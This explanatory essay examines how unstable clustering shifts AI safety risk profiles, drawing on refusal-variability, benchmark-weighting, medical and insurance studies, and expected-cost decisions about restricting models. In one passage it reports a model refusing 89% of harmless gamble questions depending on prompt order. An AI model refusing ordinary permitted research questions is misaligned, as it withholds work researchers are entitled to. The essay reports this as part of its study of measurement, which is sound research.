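Clustering can affect a risk profile before developers compare the evidence with a threshold. Researchers may use it to sort reported harms into types worth testing for, to group the prompts in a benchmark, or to find models similar enough that they can learn about one by testing another. If the groups are unstable in any of these uses, the evidence can change.

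Nobody appears to have measured how often AI systems move between risk profiles based on clusters. There is evidence on some of the ways this could happen, and researchers in other fields have measured reassignment directly.

### Four ways for a profile to change

**A system near a boundary can change groups.** Suppose k-means divides models into two groups by how often they comply with harmful requests, with group means of 20% and 60%. The boundary is at 40%, so a model at 39% belongs to the safer group. If a rerun with a slightly different set of models gives means of 18% and 58%, the boundary drops to 38% and the same model falls in the riskier group.

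Group names can swap between runs. If a company's software restricts every model in "group 2" and a rerun gives that number to the harmless group, the software will restrict the harmless models and leave the others unrestricted. Matching the new groups to the old ones before applying the rule prevents this. Written names are harder to check. A language model might call the same cluster "security testing" in one run and "hacking" in the next, and a reviewer might treat the cluster differently depending on the name.

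**The number of groups can change.** If an analysis that used to give low, medium and high risk now gives only two groups, the medium-risk systems have to join one of the others. The analysis can also group a rare, dangerous kind of failure with a common, harmless one, so that the dangerous one disappears from the profile.

Even if the groups are fixed, the tested behaviour can vary. A model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next.

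### When the same request gets different answers

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, the category changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts.

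These figures include changes from a refusal to a partial answer, so fewer prompts may have switched between refusing and fully complying. Most of the least stable prompts were requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others.

The share of prompts that changed category also depended on the temperature and the classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts changed category between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.6% at temperature 1. Over all 20 answers, the share was 32% with one classifier and 27% with another. The most stable of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, also refused the least often, so stability alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

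When refusals vary between runs, the figures in a risk profile vary more if each is based on fewer prompts. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts each have a 50% chance of a refusal, independently of each other, and the answers to the rest never change. The standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs would then be 0.8 percentage points overall, but 5.6 points for a cluster of 20 prompts with five unstable ones. A profile that lists refusal rates for many small clusters can therefore change noticeably while the overall rate hardly changes.

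Larsen found that a single answer fell in the most common category among all 20 answers 92.4% of the time, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. But the most common category can hide a serious risk. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so its most common category is "partial". At a rate of eight full answers in 20, someone who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one full answer.

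These results may not carry over to larger and newer models, but a recent model's behaviour can still depend heavily on details of the test. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with even odds. In one scenario, the choice was about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, and 1% when it described the guaranteed option first. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter.

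### How grouping prompts changes a score

Benchmarks often contain many near-copies of the same prompt. If every prompt counts equally, an attack with 80 variants has four times the influence of one with 20. Suppose the first attack succeeds 10% of the time and the second 60%. The average over the 100 prompts is 20%, but the average over the two attacks is 35%. If a clustering algorithm splits the first attack's variants into two clusters, the average over the three clusters is 27%. The same answers would put the model above a 30% threshold with two clusters and below it with three.

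Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, treat the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number *S*, they form clusters of prompts with similar embeddings and assume that all the prompts in cluster *k* have the same success probability *p*ₖ. The score is the average over clusters:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}p_k$$

They then average the scores over different values of *S*, with more weight on values that explain the observed results better.

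They tested this on two small language models, running each prompt 25 times. One set of prompts tries to make a model output control codes that could manipulate a user's terminal. These are the estimated success rates of the attacks, with 95% intervals:

| How the prompts count | Mamba 2.8B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt equally | 0.31 (0.22–0.40) | 0.21 (0.13–0.28) |
| By cluster, using text embeddings | 0.26 (0.24–0.28) | 0.24 (0.24–0.24) |
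| By cluster, using word frequencies | 0.25 (0.25–0.26) | 0.24 (0.24–0.25) |
| By group, using human labels | 0.20 (0.20–0.20) | 0.23 (0.23–0.24) |

With equal weights, Mamba looks clearly more vulnerable. Clustering by embeddings nearly closes the gap, and using the human labels reverses the order. On the three other sets of prompts, the estimates changed by only a few percentage points, so the problem was largest where Llewellyn and colleagues found that the prompts were strongly dependent on each other and the clusters differed greatly in size.

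The embedding clusters reduced the average prediction error on held-out prompts by 73% for Mamba and 41% for Pythia. They predicted slightly better than the human labels.

The narrow intervals are less convincing. The interval for Mamba with embedding clusters runs from 0.24 to 0.28, which excludes the estimate from the human labels. This can happen because the method considers only one way to divide the prompts for each value of *S*, so the intervals include uncertainty about the number of clusters but very little about which prompts belong together. They are also calculated with the existing attacks held fixed, so they don't show how the score would change with a new set.

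### Where researchers have measured reassignment

Doctors can use five subtypes of diabetes, originally found by clustering, to estimate a patient's risk of complications. Watanabe-Shimoji, Tanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease*, studied these subtypes in Japan. They identified one subtype mainly by an antibody test and used k-means for the other four, based on age at diagnosis, body mass index, blood sugar and two estimates of how the body produces and responds to insulin. For 3,952 patients, they had measurements from two dates about five years apart and repeated the clustering on the later ones:

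| Subtype at the start | Patients | Same subtype about five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Mild age-related | 1,328 | 94.8% |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 808 | 74.1% |
| Mild obesity-related | 1,163 | 69.7% |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 653 | 31.4% |

Overall, 73% of the patients kept their subtype, but the least stable subtype was the one with the highest risk of serious kidney disease. Nearly two thirds of its members moved to one of the two mild subtypes.

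A patient's label could change even if the first one was right. The patients had changed, since they were five years older and many had probably received treatment. Watanabe-Shimoji and colleagues also clustered the patients afresh, which could have moved the boundaries between the subtypes. Measurement error probably contributed too, since people with extreme values at one visit tend to have less extreme ones at the next.

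Patients can change over time, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't. Behaviour can still change under the same model name if a company updates the model without renaming it. Researchers could separate changes in behaviour from changes in the group boundaries by assigning the new answers to the old groups, which keeps the boundaries fixed, and by clustering the old answers again, which keeps the behaviour fixed.

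Insurers have a similar problem with small samples. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) sorts 84 economic sectors into five risk groups, based on claims for deaths among insured employees. An insurer can use such groups to adjust premiums. In a small sector with 0.5 expected deaths, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0 if nobody dies and 2 if one person does, so a single death can move the sector from the best group to the worst.

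To prevent this, they pull each sector's ratio towards the average before clustering. In simplified form,

$$\hat\mu_i=\alpha_i\,x_i+(1-\alpha_i)\,\mu_0$$

where *x*ᵢ is the sector's own ratio, *μ*₀ is the average ratio and *α*ᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for sectors with more data. If *α*ᵢ is 0.1 and the average is 1, the small sector's estimate is 0.9 without a death and 1.1 with one.

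van Rijn and colleagues repeated the analysis as each new year of data became available. With their method, 24% of the yearly changes in a sector's premium factor were 10% or more, compared with 53–61% for two versions of ordinary k-means. But many sectors still changed groups. The share that stayed from one year to the next was 74–76% in the best and worst groups and 51–67% in the three between them. The researchers trace much of the movement to sectors near a boundary, and each of the middle groups has two boundaries.

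These figures probably understate how much independent samples would disagree, because each analysis reused all the earlier years. But some sectors may have changed groups because they really became safer or more dangerous. The five groups lie on a single scale, so sectors mostly moved to a neighbouring group. Kinds of AI failure usually have no such order, so a system could move between two very different kinds.

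Ordinary k-means kept 84–85% of the sectors in its best group, more than the new method did. But that group consisted mostly of sectors with few or no claims, so its stability came partly from a lack of data. A language model that passes a handful of safety tests could look stably safe for the same reason. Pulling its score towards the average would make the score less extreme but could also hide a real danger in a model that few people have tested, so running more tests would be better.

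The precedent closest to a rerun on the same data is *Clustering trajectories of modelled estimates* (Afrifa-Yamoah, 2026), which grouped 201 countries by how their burden of cardiovascular disease changed between 1990 and 2023. The published figures are estimates with uncertainty intervals. Afrifa-Yamoah randomly varied each figure within its uncertainty, reclustered the countries, and repeated this 1,000 times. A country's membership probability is the share of repeats in which it returned to its original group.

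The gap statistic, a standard criterion for choosing the number of groups, selected three. But the median membership probability in the weakest group was 0.70, below the required 0.80. With two groups, the weaker group's median was 0.96, so Afrifa-Yamoah kept two. One contained 78 countries where the burden had hardly fallen, and the other contained 92 where it had typically halved. The remaining 31 countries had membership probabilities below 0.70 and stayed unassigned.

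The change from three groups to two isn't clear-cut. The silhouette score had favoured two groups from the start, but three would have been allowed if the required median had been 0.70 instead of 0.80. When Afrifa-Yamoah analysed only the 101 countries with the most precise estimates, three groups were stable. One consisted mostly of former Soviet and Eastern European countries, where the burden had risen and then fallen. Uncertain data can therefore hide a real group as well as create a false one.

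AI researchers could copy this method by asking each model the same questions many times, estimating the uncertainty of each score, and clustering the models again with scores varied by that amount. This would account for random variation in the answers, but not for a poor choice of questions.

### What to do about model C

In the earlier example with five language models, two runs gave AB|CDE and one gave ABC|DE. Suppose the developer restricts access to A and B because they give dangerous answers, and has to decide whether to restrict C as well. The consensus grouping puts C with D and E, so a developer who followed it would clear C.

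The consensus ignores the cost of a mistake. Suppose wrongly clearing C costs 10 and wrongly restricting it costs 1. If we treat the one run in three as a probability of 1/3 that C belongs with A and B, clearing it has an expected cost of 1/3 × 10 = 3.33. Restricting it has an expected cost of 2/3 × 1 = 0.67, so restricting is the better decision. More generally, restricting C is better if the probability *p* that it belongs in the restricted group satisfies

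$$p>\frac{c_{\text{restrict}}}{c_{\text{restrict}}+c_{\text{clear}}}=\frac{1}{1+10}\approx 0.09$$

where the *c*s are the costs of wrongly restricting and wrongly clearing it. With these costs, even a 10% chance of belonging with A and B is enough to justify a restriction. A majority vote is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

But the share of runs isn't a probability of harm. It may not even be a probability of belonging to a group, because it also depends on the analyst's choices, such as the starting rule for k-means.

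A model can also belong to the restricted group without being harmful. Suppose 30% of the models in that group would cause serious harm if cleared, compared with 2% of the others. If C has a 1/3 chance of belonging to the restricted group, its probability of causing harm is 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.02 = 0.11. This is above the threshold of 0.09, so restricting C is still better. If only 20% of the restricted group would cause harm, C's probability falls to 0.08, and clearing it is better. The developer therefore needs evidence of how often models in each group would cause harm, which more clustering runs can't provide.

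### Profiles without hard boundaries

**Soft membership** gives a system a share in each group instead of a single label. van Rijn and colleagues suggest it to avoid sudden changes in premiums. If one group has a premium factor of 1.0 and another 1.3, a sector with a 2/3 share in the first and a 1/3 share in the second would get a factor of 1.1, and a small change in its data would change the premium only slightly.

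This works well for prices because they can take any value. Some safety measures can also be set at many levels, such as how much of a model's use a company monitors, but the decision to release a model is usually yes or no. The shares also mean little if the groups change from run to run.

**An "undetermined" category** makes doubtful cases visible, but its cut-off should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. With a cut-off of 0.70, like Afrifa-Yamoah's, C would be undetermined because it is in its consensus group in only 67% of runs. If that share were 75%, C would be cleared, even though the remaining 25% is well above the 9% at which restricting was better.

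A study can leave a country unassigned without immediate consequences, but a company still has to decide whether to make an undetermined AI model available. If it releases such models anyway, labelling them undetermined changes nothing. Restricting them until further tests are complete would be more cautious and would give the company a reason to run the tests.

**A continuous profile** replaces groups with measurements. Mikaelson and colleagues describe each model on three axes. "Risk" in their study means a model's attitude to gambles, so the profile isn't a rating of how dangerous the model is:

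- **Level** is how cautious the model is on average over 21 scenarios.
- **Domain sensitivity** is how much its choices change when a scenario replaces bare numbers with a real situation, such as investing a pension fund.
- **Transition** is whether it switches from the gamble to the guaranteed amount suddenly or gradually as that amount rises.

A profile like this doesn't require choosing the number of groups (K), and it has no group names that could be swapped. It can also show differences that a single category would hide. In nine of 13 realistic scenarios, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its choices on bare numbers predicted, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol differed from its own prediction in only one.

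The measurements still depend on the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was especially cautious in scenarios about an AI system's own autonomy, so it would have been more cautious on average if more of the 21 scenarios had been about that. The researchers had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of the main comparison because it refused so many questions. They also warn that choices between gambles may not predict how models act in situations that matter for safety.

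A company with a continuous risk profile still needs thresholds to decide when to act. But it can set them according to the consequences of a mistake, instead of accepting whatever boundary a clustering algorithm finds.

**A distribution of responses** keeps the variation between answers instead of reducing it to a label. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, ask a model the same question many times and record the share *p*ᵢ of each outcome *i*. If each outcome has a cost *C*ᵢ, the expected loss is

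$$L=\sum_i p_i\,C_i$$

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, answers it partially 4% of the time and answers it fully 1% of the time. If these outcomes cause losses of 0, 10 and 1,000, the expected loss is 10.4. An estimate based only on the most common outcome, refusal, would be 0.

Combining outcomes can distort this result too. If an analyst combines partial and full answers into "not refused" and assigns them all a loss of 10, the expected loss falls to 0.5. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat this grouping as part of the measurement and recommend validating it. In one of their tests, a model classified a borrower as low, medium or high risk. With one wording of the question, the model sometimes gave the wrong category first and then corrected it. Scoring only the first category marked these answers wrong, while scoring the whole text marked every answer right.

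Rare outcomes also take many runs to detect. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent runs. In the example above, missing the full answers would reduce the estimated loss from 10.4 to about 0.4.
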